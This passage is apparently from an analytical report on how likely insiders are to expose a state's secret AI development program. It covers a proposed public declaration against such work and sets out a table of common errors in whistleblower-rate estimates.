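A cheaper measure would target staff who don't think the breach is wrong. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If such a declaration raised the number of staff who thought the breach was wrong from 30 to 100, the middle estimate would rise from 4 to 14 percent. However, a leader who was secretly running the program could make the same declaration, and loyal staff might take it as part of the cover story.

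### How the estimate goes wrong

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting all staff instead of those who know | The estimate implies disclosures that never happened. At 0.15 percent, the 60,000 Soviet staff would have produced 90 a year. |
| Combining a rate per employee with a count of people who know | Every small program looks leakproof. Grimes's lowest rate gives 100 insiders a 0.04 percent chance of exposure in a year. |
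| Using a rate for reports to anyone able to act | Exposure looks certain within a year, even with ten insiders. |
| Adding adjustments for fear, doubt and loyalty to a rate that already includes them | The result is well below the rate in known concealed programs. |
| Treating colleagues as independent | The chance of a report approaches 100 percent as years pass, and a long silence seems to prove compliance. |
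| Learning only from exposed secrets | Every program in the sample ends in disclosure. |
| Treating public silence as silence toward everyone | An intelligence service later reveals that a defector had told it years before. |
| Presenting the middle estimate as a finding | The decision changes when someone repeats the calculation with the low or high column. |

The last error is the easiest to make, because 14 percent looks more precise than a range of 4 to 58 percent. If a state would inspect a suspected site at one end of that range but not at the other, it most needs better evidence on the secrecy multiplier. Researchers could interview former staff of declassified secret programs and ask whether they thought the work was wrong, whom they considered telling and what stopped them.
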